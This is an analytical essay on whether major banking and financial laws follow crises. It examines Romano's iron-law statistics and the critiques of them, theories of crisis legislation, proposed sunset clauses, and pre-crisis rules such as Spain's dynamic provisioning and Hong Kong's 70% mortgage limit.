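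Romano called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of the crisis ending. Ten laws met that test: two from the Great Depression, six from the savings and loan crisis and two from the global financial crisis. The other fifteen did not. The crisis periods, with the two extra years added, take up 21 of the 84 years, which allows a simple comparison:

- Crisis periods: 10 laws ÷ 21 years = 0.48 laws a year
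- Other years: 15 laws ÷ 63 years = 0.24 laws a year

Congress therefore passed important banking laws about twice as often per year in crisis periods. But it passed 60% of them at other times, because there were three times as many non-crisis years.

Ten banking laws passed in the 21 crisis-period years, compared with the five expected at the ordinary rate. Crises might therefore account for about five extra laws in 84 years. The count can't be used to identify which five, because it classifies laws as "crisis-driven" by date rather than by cause.

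Romano also used a logit model, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to possible influences on it, to relate whether Congress passed at least one of the laws in a given year to whether that year fell in a crisis period. The coefficient was 1.35, which means the odds of a law were about 3.9 times as high in crisis-period years (*e*^1.35 ≈ 3.9). The same ratio can be calculated directly from the list of laws. Congress passed at least one in 10 of the 21 crisis-period years, for odds of 10 to 11, and in 12 of the 63 other years, for odds of 12 to 51.

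The chance of a law in a given year rose from 19% to 48%, making a law two and a half times as likely. The odds ratio is 3.9, but this does not mean that a law was almost four times as likely. The number of laws only doubled, because three of the calm years brought two laws each. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3, a slight effect, to about 11, a very large one.

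The cutoff of two years matters as well. Romano chose it because a new governing majority may need time to act, because each Congress lasts two years, and because Congress tends to pass more laws in its second year than its first. These are sensible reasons, but one year or three would also have been defensible. With the same 25 laws, the results are:

| Crisis period ends | Crisis-period years | Laws in those years | Laws in other years | Ratio of yearly rates |
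|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the crisis | 17 | 7 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 1 year later | 19 | 8 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 2 years later (Romano) | 21 | 10 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 3 years later | 23 | 12 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 5 years later | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2.3 |

The odds ratio stays above one throughout, but one or two laws can change it substantially. Shortening the cutoff from two years to one excludes the laws of 1935 and 1993 and lowers the ratio to about 2.6, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 7.8, which includes the possibility of no effect. Both laws extended agencies that Congress had created during the crisis itself, so it seems fair to count them as part of the response. Lengthening the cutoff to three years adds two laws from 1994, one of which loosened the rules by letting banks expand across state lines.

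Romano's sources date the savings and loan crisis from 1984, but most savings and loan associations were already losing money in 1981. Starting the crisis in 1981 would leave the ratio at about 2.0. It would also make the Garn-St. Germain Act of 1982, which loosened the industry's rules, a crisis law, and therefore an exception to the iron law, under which crisis laws only ever add regulation.

Romano's other test, a runs test, is less convincing than it looks. It checks whether events bunch together more than they would by chance. Crisis-driven laws were strongly bunched, with a test statistic of −4.06 (anything beyond about −2 is unusual), while the remaining laws showed no pattern, at 0.65. But Romano defined crisis-driven laws as those that fell within three short periods, so they would look bunched over 84 years even if they were scattered at random within those periods. The logit model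 doesn't have this flaw, because it pools all the laws before testing their timing.

Many of the fifteen laws from calm years are weak evidence against the view that serious rules come only after disasters. Romano notes that three from the 1990s contained deregulatory measures. Others had "deregulation" or "regulatory relief" in their titles, and one from 2003 dealt with clearing cheques. But at least four of the fifteen tightened control of banks: the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a 1966 law that expanded regulators' enforcement powers, and two laws of 1978, on foreign banks and on loans to bank insiders. A scandal over insider loans prompted the last of these. The 1956 law is the best counterexample, because Congress passed it out of worry about what a few growing companies might do.

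Counting only the laws that tightened the rules would widen the gap between crisis periods and calm years beyond two to one. That would be stronger evidence that rules are more likely after a disaster, but it still would not show that they come only after one.

### A disagreement about what the iron law claims

The conclusion of Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022) seems to contradict Romano's. They tested whether Congress passes major financial laws "only when financial crises arise", which they said nobody had analysed empirically. Romano relied on the FDIC's judgement of which laws were important, but they ranked laws by citations, using the same principle that search engines use to rank web pages. The crisis hypothesis fitted securities laws strongly but banking laws far less well. They concluded that reformers would be unwise to push for changes to banking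 only after a crisis.

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Romano once described major financial legislation as "invariably crisis driven". *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which Conti-Brown co-wrote, quotes and disputes that phrase. Taken literally, it means that every major financial law follows a crisis. In the 2024 paper, Romano instead claims that Congress invariably passes a law after a crisis, and that such laws regulate more heavily than others. She adds that laws passed in calm years also increase regulation, and that this is "fully consistent with the iron law".

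Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge are right that most important banking laws do not need a crisis, and Romano can still be right that crises bring laws. In Romano's data, all three crises brought laws, but only 10 of the 25 laws came in a crisis period. Only Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's claim bears directly on the argument that AI safety rules must wait for a disaster.

The claim that every crisis brings a law is also harder to establish than Romano's three cases out of three might suggest. In a calm year, the chance of an important banking law was 19%. At that rate, three periods as long as Romano's crisis periods (seven, ten and six years) would all contain at least one law about half the time, even if crises had no effect. The bank failures of 2023 might be a first exception, since Congress passed no major banking law after them. A defender of the claim could answer that they were too brief to count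 as a financial crisis. Romano's sources define a crisis by severe stress in the banking sector together with government intervention, which leaves room to argue either way.

The two sides also disagree about which laws to count. Romano argues that a list made in hindsight by a banking agency captures the most relevant statutes, and rejects Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's list as unsuitable for testing the iron law. Neither method is neutral. An agency will tend to remember the laws it works with, which is presumably why the agency's list includes a law on cheque clearing as well as Dodd-Frank. Romano also limited the study to banking, which left out the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These are among the best examples of laws that followed a crash, and including them would have strengthened Romano's result. Banner's evidence is also about securities, so it agrees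 with Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge's finding that the hypothesis works best for securities laws.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* instead uses case studies of seven landmark laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, the relief law passed early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It identifies financial crises as an important trigger but finds others too, including close elections, the merger of two giant companies and the pandemic. It argues that it is almost impossible to predict which events will lead Congress to act. Seven hand-picked laws cannot show how often financial laws follow crises. The CARES Act is also weak evidence against the idea that laws follow disasters, because the pandemic, though not a financial crisis, had already killed many people and shut much of the economy when Congress acted.

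### Whether laws passed after crises are heavier

Romano measured how heavily laws regulate by counting the words "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required", which usually signal an obligation. The crisis-driven laws contained an average of 1,220 of them, against 339 in the others. These laws also had almost three times as many words such as "if", "except" and "unless", which Romano used to measure complexity. The difference remained when Romano controlled for the year each law passed, so it isn't simply a result of laws getting wordier over time. But the crisis group has only ten laws, so one very long law, such as Dodd-Frank, which runs to more than 800 pages, can raise the average.

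Romano then counted the same words in the part of the federal code that contains banking regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write. It held 363 words of obligation when the Great Depression began and 29,288 when the global financial crisis began. The pace varied a great deal:

| Period | Important banking laws passed | Yearly growth in words of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression and after (1929–37) | 2 | 12.0% |
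| "Long Great Society" (1961–76) | 1 | 10.3% |
| Savings and loan crisis and after (1984–95) | 8 | 2.4% |
| Global financial crisis and after (2007–12) | 2 | 10.8% |

The years from 1961 to 1976 had no banking crisis by Romano's definition and only one of the 25 laws, yet banking regulation grew almost as fast as it did after 2007. Agencies across the federal government were writing rules quickly in that period, mostly under powers they already had. The savings and loan crisis led to more laws than the other two crises combined, but regulation grew slowly. Romano considered several explanations, including that the crisis was regional and that a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress for most of it, but found none fully satisfactory.

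A regression that included a linear upward trend did associate crises with extra regulation. But the number of words had grown closer to exponentially, and a straight line fitted to such a curve runs below it at both ends and above it in the middle. The Great Depression and the global financial crisis fall near the two ends, so they would tend to look like periods of unusually heavy regulation whatever had caused the growth. When Romano allowed the trend to curve, the effect of the Great Depression was no longer statistically significant, but the effects of the two later crises were.

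Romano also found that in the year after a law passed, the number of words of obligation in the regulations grew by an average of 17% if the law was crisis-driven and 2.6% if it was not. This comparison covers only six crisis-driven laws and eleven others, because Romano excluded laws that came too close together to separate. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the measure and the method. In the simple comparison, it was significant for percentage growth but not for the number of words added, and a regression gave the opposite pattern. Romano acknowledges this inconsistency and has no explanation for it.

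The economist Francesco Trebbi, the paper's discussant at a Stanford conference, accepted that regulation follows crises but did not find the evidence conclusive. Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"*, objected first to the choice of crises, because banking crises are only one kind of financial crisis. A list that also includes currency and inflation crises has twelve episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering 32 of those 102 years. If nearly a third of all years are crisis years, and the years just after them count too, it is hard to pass a law that does not follow a crisis.

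Trebbi's more damaging objection was that word counts cannot distinguish regulation from deregulation. A law that removes a restriction may need many words to specify who is exempt and on what conditions. He and two colleagues had built an index of what firms spend on complying with rules, and Trebbi compared it with a word count. The two measures differed for the American oil and gas industry, where an energy law loosened regulation in 2005 and the government tightened it again after the 2010 BP oil spill. They agreed more closely for hospitals after the Affordable Care Act.

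Romano's word count of banking regulation has risen almost without interruption. Its largest dip came in the late 1990s, and it passed its old peak within three years of the low point. Romano takes this as evidence against Coffee's idea that regulation rises and falls in waves. But Trebbi also points to an index built from four actual policies: limits on branches, caps on interest rates, and the separation of commercial banks from investment banks and from insurers. Congress removed most of those restrictions between 1980 and 1999. *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps* likewise finds two peaks in almost a century, after the 1930s and after 2008–09, with a long wave of deregulation starting in the 1980s between them. Banking rules seem to have kept getting longer while banks gained the freedom to do more.

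Laws passed after a crisis may also be long and complicated for more than one reason. Romano stresses that legislators act in haste and with little information. Trebbi answers that a crisis itself provides information, and that the added length and complexity may reflect what legislators have learned from it. We can't determine from a law's word count whether it reflects panic or learning.

### Scandals and rules in 26 countries

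All this evidence comes from two countries. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, studied 26 countries from as early as 1800 to 2015. They found 2,244 accounting frauds and other company scandals in leading newspapers, and used legal records and histories to identify 1,081 new rules on financial reporting and investor protection. They left out general financial crises, so most of their scandals were much smaller than the disasters in the argument about AI.

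They asked whether a country that had recently had scandals was more likely to adopt a rule, after accounting for how many rules it had already been adopting. Economists call this a Granger causality test. Despite the name, it can show that one series helps to predict another but not that the first causes the second.

Scandals helped to predict new rules, but only slightly. The chance of a new rule in a given year was 16% after three years without a scandal and 22% after three years that each had one. Recent rule-making in the same country was a better predictor. The chance was 15% after three years without a new rule and 31% after three years that each had one. Adding recent financial crises to the model did not improve its predictions.

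Scandals also tended to follow new rules, and this link was stronger than the one from scandals to rules. New rules in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a scandal from 21% to 35%. One possible reason is that firms moved their misconduct to areas that the new rules did not cover. Another is that a rule can turn tolerated behaviour into a scandal. Before 1977 many American companies regarded bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made them a crime that year, and over the next two decades the Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than fifty cases. Hail and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, but they found that scandals did not become less common after new rules, as one would hope if the rules worked.

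The link from scandals to rules was detectable only between 1946 and 1970, so the evidence for it rests largely on about 25 years. It may have been weaker before the war because fewer governments were elected and subject to public pressure, and because colonial powers or conquerors had imposed some of the laws. Its disappearance after 1970 may be a statistical problem. The 26 countries together averaged about 4 scandals a year before 1970 and 33 a year afterwards, and Britain had only six years without one. When nearly every year has a scandal, few calm years are left for comparison. Alternatively, regulators may have begun to react sooner.

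Scandals predicted rules in 14 of the 26 countries, and the link was clear in emerging markets but not in developed ones. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, the link mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for economic conditions. The international evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that rules are more likely after trouble, but much less than the famous American examples would suggest.

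### How rules loosen during booms

A count of new laws can miss a government that stops enforcing old ones. Dagher tried to capture this in ten booms and busts by measuring supervision and credit subsidies as well as legislation. Policy counted as "pro-cyclical" if it encouraged lending and rising prices in the boom, or restricted credit in the bust. Governments relaxed rules as markets rose, and often added to the boom by subsidising credit.

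Britain in the 1820s shows how this could happen. The Bubble Act was still in force, and as promoters floated dubious companies, some legislators called for stricter enforcement. Members of Parliament who had invested in the companies or sat on their boards opposed this, and Parliament repealed the Act in June 1825. A panic followed late that year, and by the end of 1826 nearly a tenth of English banks had failed.

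Parliament's first response to the crisis included an act of 1826 that allowed banks outside a 65-mile radius of London to have more than six partners and to issue tradable shares. The old restriction had kept banks small and short of capital, and Parliament relaxed it to make them safer. A researcher who counted only restrictions would record this safety measure as deregulation after a crisis.

Dagher's account also suggests how the Bubble Act fits into the cycle. The Act began as a favour to the South Sea Company, but Dagher thinks only public hostility after the crash can explain why Parliament kept it and went on enforcing it. A crisis can preserve an existing rule, and a list of new laws would not show that effect either.

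Dagher's sample comes mostly from a list of famous bubbles, so it leaves out booms that ended gently. A boom that a government calmed by tightening its rules in time would not have become famous enough to make the list. The cases are also not fully independent, since Ireland, Spain and the United States all took part in the same worldwide boom of the 2000s. To judge which way policy was moving, Dagher relied on histories written by people who already knew how each boom had ended.

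A continuous record of calm and crisis years avoids some of these problems. Mahmood's *Measuring Bank Regulations* uses newspaper articles published between 1926 and 2023 to build an index of how strictly the United States regulated its banks. When regulation loosened, bank shares and lending rose in the short term, and a crisis became more likely later on. Rules about credit were especially good predictors of crises, and the pattern also appeared in five other English-speaking countries. The index has its own bias, because newspapers write more about regulation when it is controversial.

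Dagher's cycle and Mahmood's index make it harder to compare crisis periods with other years. If governments tend to relax their rules while markets rise, the calm years include periods when politicians had little interest in regulating, and some of the rules adopted after a crash only restore those relaxed during the boom.

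## Explanations of why legislators act after crises

Congress has passed important banking laws about twice as often during and soon after banking crises as at other times. Scholars have several rival explanations for this. They disagree about whether a new law requires a disaster, who decides what goes into it, and how long it lasts. In most of these explanations, a politician who prevents a crisis faces the downsides immediately and may never get any credit.

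### Costs now, benefits later

Suppose a country faces a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year, and a crisis costs 1,000. A new rule would halve the chance to 2% but cost 100 in its first year, while banks raised capital and lent less. The rule would save an average of 20 a year (2% × 1,000).

- Over 30 years: 30 × 20 = 600 saved, for a cost of 100
- Over 4 years: 4 × 20 = 80 saved, for a cost of 100

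The rule is well worth its cost to the country, even after allowing for interest. But a legislator who will leave office in four years and counts only what happens before then would vote against it.

That legislator would also struggle to claim credit for the 80. The rule raises the chance of four years without a crisis only from 85% to 92%, so voters would usually see four calm years with or without it. If it passed, they would also hear banks complain about its cost.

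After a crisis, the same legislator might vote for the same rule. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call availability bias. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, uses it to explain why the public and regulators ignore the threat of a crisis during booms and fixate on it afterwards. If voters come to believe that the yearly chance of a crisis is 10% and that the rule would cut it to 5%, the rule appears to save 50 a year, or 200 within the four years. The true risk may not have changed, and it may even have fallen, because lenders are usually cautious after a crash. McDonnell warns that stricter rules can then hold back credit when the economy most needs it.

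Some politicians look further ahead than this example assumes, since many legislators stay in office for decades and their parties outlast them. And if the rule cost 60 instead of 100, even the departing legislator would support it without a crisis. The timing problem makes preventive rules harder to pass, but they can still pass without a disaster.

### Public alarm and ready-made proposals

The theory that Romano calls the iron law adds public alarm and the difficulty of repeal. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), sets it out in four steps:

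1. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about the causes.
2. Because it is in a hurry, it adopts proposals that already exist, and these often fit the problem badly.
3. The laws contain mistakes, partly because financial firms change their behaviour in response to rules.
4. The mistakes are hard to correct, because a repeal has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president.

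Legislators want to be re-elected, and when the press is demanding action, acting is easier to defend than waiting for the facts. They can also leave the hard decisions to an agency, then take credit if its rules work and blame it if they don't. Dodd-Frank required agencies to write about 400 rules, and four years later they had finished just over half.

Romano's best example of a poorly suited proposal comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act required companies to report on their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate, and to have an auditor confirm the report. Congress copied this requirement from the 1991 law on bank failures, although banks already had government examiners and most companies did not. According to Romano, nobody analysed what the requirement would cost companies of different sizes. Congress exempted the smallest companies eight years later.

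Romano explains the role of ready-made proposals by drawing on John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how issues reach the top of the federal government's agenda. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on for years, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A law becomes possible when somebody brings all three together. A focusing event (a sudden, vivid event that moves a problem to the top of the agenda) makes this easier. Advocates then present their existing proposal as the answer. Deposit insurance fits this account well, since its supporters had been proposing it for decades before the bank runs of 1933.

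Kingdon's account allows for rules before a disaster more readily than Romano's does. An election can bring Kingdon's three streams (problems, policies and politics) together without a disaster, and a disaster may produce no rules if nobody has a workable proposal ready.

Romano's case against laws made in a crisis also has a weakness, which Romano partly concedes. Rules that experts write slowly can fail too, which suggests that haste is not the main problem. The Basel Committee spent years on Basel II without pressure from a crisis, and Romano thinks the Basel accords made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks around the world to invest heavily in mortgages. Romano blames this failure on uncertainty and political bargaining, which would also affect laws written in calm times.

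### Interest groups and coalitions

Coffee starts from the economist Mancur Olson's work on why some groups organise and others don't. Suppose a rule would save 100 million savers $10 each and cost ten banks $100 million each. Both totals are $1 billion, but no saver will spend a week lobbying for $10, while every bank will hire lobbyists. So in normal times the banks win. After a crash, ambitious politicians can gain votes by organising the savers, and reform passes. Then public attention drifts and the industry regains its influence.

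Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), Coffee describes the second half of the cycle as a "death by a thousand cuts" that often removes most of the reform. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will spread through the financial system, are especially vulnerable to this. Pension funds and unions usually represent investors, but they may side with the banks if a rule threatens lending and jobs.

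There is good evidence that Coffee underrates the industry's opponents. Romano points out that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time. Businesses also often disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. New groups formed after 2008 and stayed active. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) describes Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, and Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests that sent regulators a 325-page comment on a single rule. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2016) found that small advocacy groups had opposed the financial industry much more successfully than existing theories predict. But Taub thinks the industry still outnumbers and outspends them.

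The economic historians Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber put less weight on crises and argue that banking law reflects bargains between interest groups that can last for generations. In the United States, a coalition of small banks and farmers' movements dominated for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, until an alliance of very large banks and city activists replaced it. If they are right, major laws should follow shifts in the balance between groups, whether or not banks are failing. Deposit insurance fits this account too, because it mainly helped small banks and large banks opposed it. But a lasting coalition can't explain why Congress rejected deposit insurance for almost fifty years and then adopted it within months of a nationwide run.

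Conti-Brown and a co-author doubt that such lasting coalitions exist. The seven landmark laws they studied came from temporary alliances, some of which broke up while Congress was still debating. They also dispute Romano's view that legislators adopt ready-made proposals, because most proposals, including the plan for the Federal Reserve, changed substantially before becoming law. Their account describes individual laws well, but it is hard to test because, under it, almost any event might or might not lead to a law.

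| Account | When major laws should pass | What should happen to them later |
|---|---|---|
| Romano | During or soon after a crisis | They last, mistakes included |
| Kingdon | When a problem, a proposal and political support coincide | No clear prediction |
| Coffee | Soon after a crisis | The industry wears them down |
| Calomiris and Haber | When the balance between interest groups shifts | They last as long as the winning coalition |
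| Conti-Brown and co-author | After many kinds of event, few of them predictable | No clear prediction |

Romano and Coffee disagree most clearly about what happens after a law passes, yet both cite the internal-controls rule as evidence. Coffee says it shows that officials soon correct the flaws in a crisis law, while Romano draws the opposite conclusion because the correction took eight years and an act of Congress. Congress has loosened Dodd-Frank but not repealed it, an outcome that falls between their predictions.

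### How news of scandals changes opinion

Most of these explanations assume that bad news about banks makes voters want stricter rules. In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested that assumption in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They surveyed 27,673 people in early 2020, about 17,500 of whom took part in an experiment. Each participant read one randomly assigned mock news article. Five of the eight articles described a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's mistreatment of its customers. Participants in the comparison group read about an ordinary company, such as the retailer Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements, including one that bankers who take excessive risks should face jail, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

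Each scandal article raised average support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, roughly as if one reader in ten had moved up a full point and nobody else had moved. When the researchers repeated the experiment later that year with different banks and scandals, the effect was smaller, at 0.06 points. Results were less consistent within individual countries. The effect appeared in the United States and Germany only the first time, in Britain only the second, and in Switzerland neither time, though some of these differences may be due to chance. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, anger accounted for part of the effect.

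Participants answered soon after reading, so these results don't show whether the change would last until a vote in Congress. The articles were also about misconduct, and a disaster does not always have a culprit. Having one may have mattered in 2010. Dodd-Frank was stuck in the Senate that April, 19 months after Lehman Brothers failed, when senators questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs about how it had made money during the crisis. Republicans dropped their filibuster after the public outcry. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings gave journalists a clear story and made Goldman's chief executive the face of finance. But the House had already passed its version and Senate Democrats were only one vote short of breaking a filibuster, so the hearings may have changed the bill's timing more than its outcome.

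Not every scandal leads to stricter regulation. FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022, bringing down its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Prospect magazine's review of their 2026 book, Culpepper and Lee think this scandal could have led to stricter rules, but Republicans and Democrats never agreed on what it meant.

### Weaker governments after crises

Crises also tend to weaken the governments that have to respond to them. In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) compared politics in 70 countries up to five years before and after financial crises. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote was more than 6 percentage points lower, against a sample average of 56%, and the opposition's share was 8 points higher. The researchers counted whichever government held office after the crisis, so the drop does not simply reflect voters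 punishing the party in charge when the crisis began. In surveys from 60 countries, the share of people who placed themselves in the political centre also fell after most kinds of crisis, though the change in the United States was negligible.

If weaker governments pass fewer reforms, crises could make new rules less likely even while voters demand them. Mian and colleagues call their evidence that weaker governments pass fewer reforms "less clear-cut", and they were mainly concerned with debt relief, which sets borrowers directly against lenders. Bank regulation may divide voters less, and a government that has lost a few points of support can often still pass a popular bill.

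The American record suggests that Congress can act before the stalemate begins. According to the abstract of Romano's *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2025), the important banking laws of crisis periods tended to come from large, united House majorities. Party leaders often restricted amendments, and many of the bills never had a legislative hearing. Laws from calmer periods usually reached the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement. Dodd-Frank passed in July 2010, and the Democrats lost the House that November. Mian and colleagues describe the stalemate that followed as normal after a financial crisis.

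The effect of public alarm on these laws is also hard to separate from the effect of large majorities. The elections of 1932 and 2008 took place during crises and brought in Democrats who already wanted more regulation. The crises helped them win, but with so few cases we can't tell how much of the legislation came from alarm and how much from the change of government.

### Hasty laws or a rare chance for reform

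Romano and Coffee agree that laws passed after crises are often flawed. Romano thinks the greater danger is that a bad law will last, while Coffee is more concerned that Congress will do too little or nothing.

Taub mostly sides with Coffee and denies that Congress legislated in ignorance in 2010. More than 100 books about the crisis were already in print, and the official inquiry had been holding public hearings since January. The main causes, excessive borrowing and reliance on short-term loans that lenders could suddenly withdraw, were familiar from earlier crises. This argument is good on the broad causes but less convincing on the details of the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act. Romano notes that the act also made companies disclose their use of minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the crash.

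Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law passed in a crisis would lapse after five or six years unless Congress voted to renew it. A panel of independent experts would first judge the law against criteria written into it, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. By then, people would know more about what had caused the crisis and what the law had done. Congress created the regulator of futures trading with a sunset clause in 1974, and has kept renewing the agency. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed laws to review their agencies in this way, but none closed a major agency.

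Congress has seldom put expiry dates in crisis laws, and Romano suspects that legislators don't want a later Congress to undo work that carries their names. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for some of its surveillance powers because members of both parties were uneasy about them. Sarbanes-Oxley, passed less than a year later, had no expiry date.

Coffee objects, as Taub recounts it, that reformers would "have to win twice", the second time after the public had lost interest. Expiry dates would also favour deregulation, because they would apply to laws that add regulation but not to laws that remove it. Under Romano's plan, Dodd-Frank would have lapsed by 2016 unless Congress renewed it. Republicans, most of whom had opposed the act, controlled both houses by then. The 1999 law that repealed much of the separation between commercial and investment banking would have stayed in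 force without another vote.

Romano answers that the industry would find it harder to dominate a public review in Congress than the quiet rule-writing in agencies, where Coffee believes it already wins. But an expiry date lets opponents end a law by blocking its renewal, when they would otherwise have to pass a repeal. Romano recognises this danger and suggests limiting debate, as the Senate does for some budget bills, so that a minority could not prevent a vote. Without such a limit, expiry dates would probably weaken regulation whether or not the rules were working.

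Taub would keep the law in force and hold public "sunlight hearings" every five or six years, at which campaigners and industry representatives would testify. This avoids accidental expiry, but Congress could listen to the testimony and do nothing. McDonnell considers automatic triggers, which tighten or loosen a rule when some measure reaches a preset level. After a crash, for example, legislators could decide that capital requirements will rise whenever lending grows unusually fast. The increase would then take effect during a boom, when legislators would be unlikely to vote for it. The trigger would work only if the chosen measure tracked the real danger and banks could not easily manipulate it.

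Romano also wants agencies to test rules on a small scale before applying them to everyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this in 2004, when it ran a randomised trial of looser restrictions on short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. It repealed one of the restrictions in 2007 based on the results. It brought back a limited version after the financial crisis, under pressure from opponents of the repeal.

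## Financial rules proposed before a crisis and what became of them

Spain is the clearest exception to the claim that financial rules only follow disasters. In 2000 it adopted a binding rule because of a forecast, eight years before its banks needed the protection. Hong Kong's bank supervisors did something similar in 1991. American officials also had warnings about derivatives and subprime mortgages, but took little effective action on either until the crisis of 2007–08.

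### Spain's provisions for future losses

Banks set aside part of their profit, called a provision, to cover loans that look unlikely to be repaid. Few loans go bad in a boom, so by 1999 Spanish banks were making the smallest provisions in the OECD, the club of rich countries. This worried officials at the central bank, the Banco de España, according to its *Report on the financial and banking crisis in Spain, 2008-2014*. Lending was growing at double-digit rates even after inflation, and they remembered that banks had relaxed their standards in the previous boom and then suffered in the recession. Spain had also just joined the euro, so it could no longer raise its own interest rates (Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero, *Dynamic provisioning*, 2012).

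From mid-2000 the central bank therefore made banks build up an extra fund in good years and let them draw on it in bad ones. In the version that applied from 2005, the yearly addition was:

*α* × growth in loans + *β* × total loans − provisions for loans already in trouble

The values of *α* and *β* depended on how risky the loans were. For medium-risk loans they were 1.8% and 0.65%. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of these loans:

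- Good year (loans grew by 150, provisions of 2 for bad loans): 2.7 + 6.5 − 2 = 7.2 added to the fund
- Bad year (no growth, provisions of 15 for bad loans): 0 + 6.5 − 15 = −8.5, so the bank takes 8.5 from the fund

Profit falls by 9.2 in the good year and by only 6.5 in the bad one, although bad loans cost far more in the bad year. But the fund could hold at most 125% of *α* times the loans, or 22.5 here, and three such bad years would exhaust it.

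The central bank could already write accounting rules for banks, with the approval of the national accounting institute, so it did not need a new law. Banks complained that the rule cut their reported profits and disadvantaged them against European rivals. International accounting bodies objected that it smoothed profits and hid the banks' real condition. By 2004 provisions had grown to several times the value of bad loans, and new European accounting standards were about to take effect. The central bank lowered the ceiling on provisions, which freed €14 billion, although banks had to keep that money as reserves. Lending growth then rose to about 25% a year in 2006.

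The fund peaked at about €26 billion at the end of 2007. Romero and Sola (2015), in *The decline in loan-loss provisions*, put Spanish banks' total provisions from 2008 to 2014 at about €290 billion, so the fund covered roughly 9% of that total. In 2012 Spain borrowed about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks.

The fund was too small mainly because officials had designed it for a milder cycle. Their simulations assumed a four-year boom with lending growing by 13% a year, but the actual boom lasted eight years, with lending growing by 16% a year. Duarte Neves, a former vice-governor of Portugal's central bank, notes in *The Countercyclical Provisions of the Banco de España, 2000-2016* that they also based the formula on half the previous cycle's average loss rate. He doubts that any provisioning rule could have contained a boom driven by such a large fall in interest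 rates. Limits on the size of mortgages might have done more. The Banco de España urged banks to keep mortgages below 80% of a property's value but did not impose a limit.

The fund still did some good. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) used a register of nearly all business loans in Spain to measure its effects. The formula affected banks differently, depending on the kinds of loans they had made. The paper compared how different banks changed their lending to the same firm at the same time, so the firm's own need for credit could not explain the difference.

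Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) reported in a preprint that banks facing larger provisions in 2000 cut their lending more, but that firms that borrowed from them replaced the lost credit from other sources within three quarters. This fits Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero's view that the rule gave banks a cushion against losses but hardly slowed the boom.

During the crisis, firms could not switch lenders so easily. A buffer one percentage point larger led to 9 percentage points more credit for firms, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher chance of survival. A one-point difference in the buffer is large, since the whole €26 billion came to only about 1.5% of Spanish banks' loans. Two of the four researchers worked at the Banco de España, and one of them, Jesús Saurina, had co-written the original simulations, so they had a stake in the findings. But Fernández de Lis, who had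 also worked on those simulations, was much less enthusiastic about the results.

### Hong Kong's mortgage limit

Hong Kong's experience looks more like a success. The city ties its currency to the US dollar, so it could not raise interest rates to cool a property boom either. In 1991 its banking law still counted loans of up to 90% of a home's value as ordinary residential mortgages, which worried bank supervisors. Their talks with the banks led to a 70% limit, according to *Evolution of 70% loan-to-value policy* (2009) by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's central bank. The limit began as an understanding between banks and their supervisor, so it is weaker evidence than Spain's binding rule against the claim that rules only follow disasters.

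If a mortgage is limited to 70% of a home's value, the bank can sell the home and recover its money unless the price falls by more than 30%. With a 90% limit, a fall of just over 10% is enough to leave it short. Hong Kong property prices fell by as much as 70% between 1997 and 2003 (HKMA, *Discussant's Remarks at AMPF 2021 and MAS-BIS Conference on Macro-Financial Stability Policy*, 2021), yet Hong Kong had no banking crisis that required wholesale government support. *Timely, Sustained and Effective Macroprudential Policy* (McCauley and Schenk, 2023) credits the mortgage policy, which the authorities had reinforced before the crash, but adds that local economic and political conditions helped them adopt it.

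A 70% fall would leave even a cautious lender short, so the banks must have survived largely because most borrowers kept paying. In one simulation, a 90% limit would have raised the share of mortgages in arrears after the first year of the crash from 0.84% to 1.7%. This suggests the stricter limit halved arrears, but even 1.7% is low, and the banks might have survived without the stricter limit.

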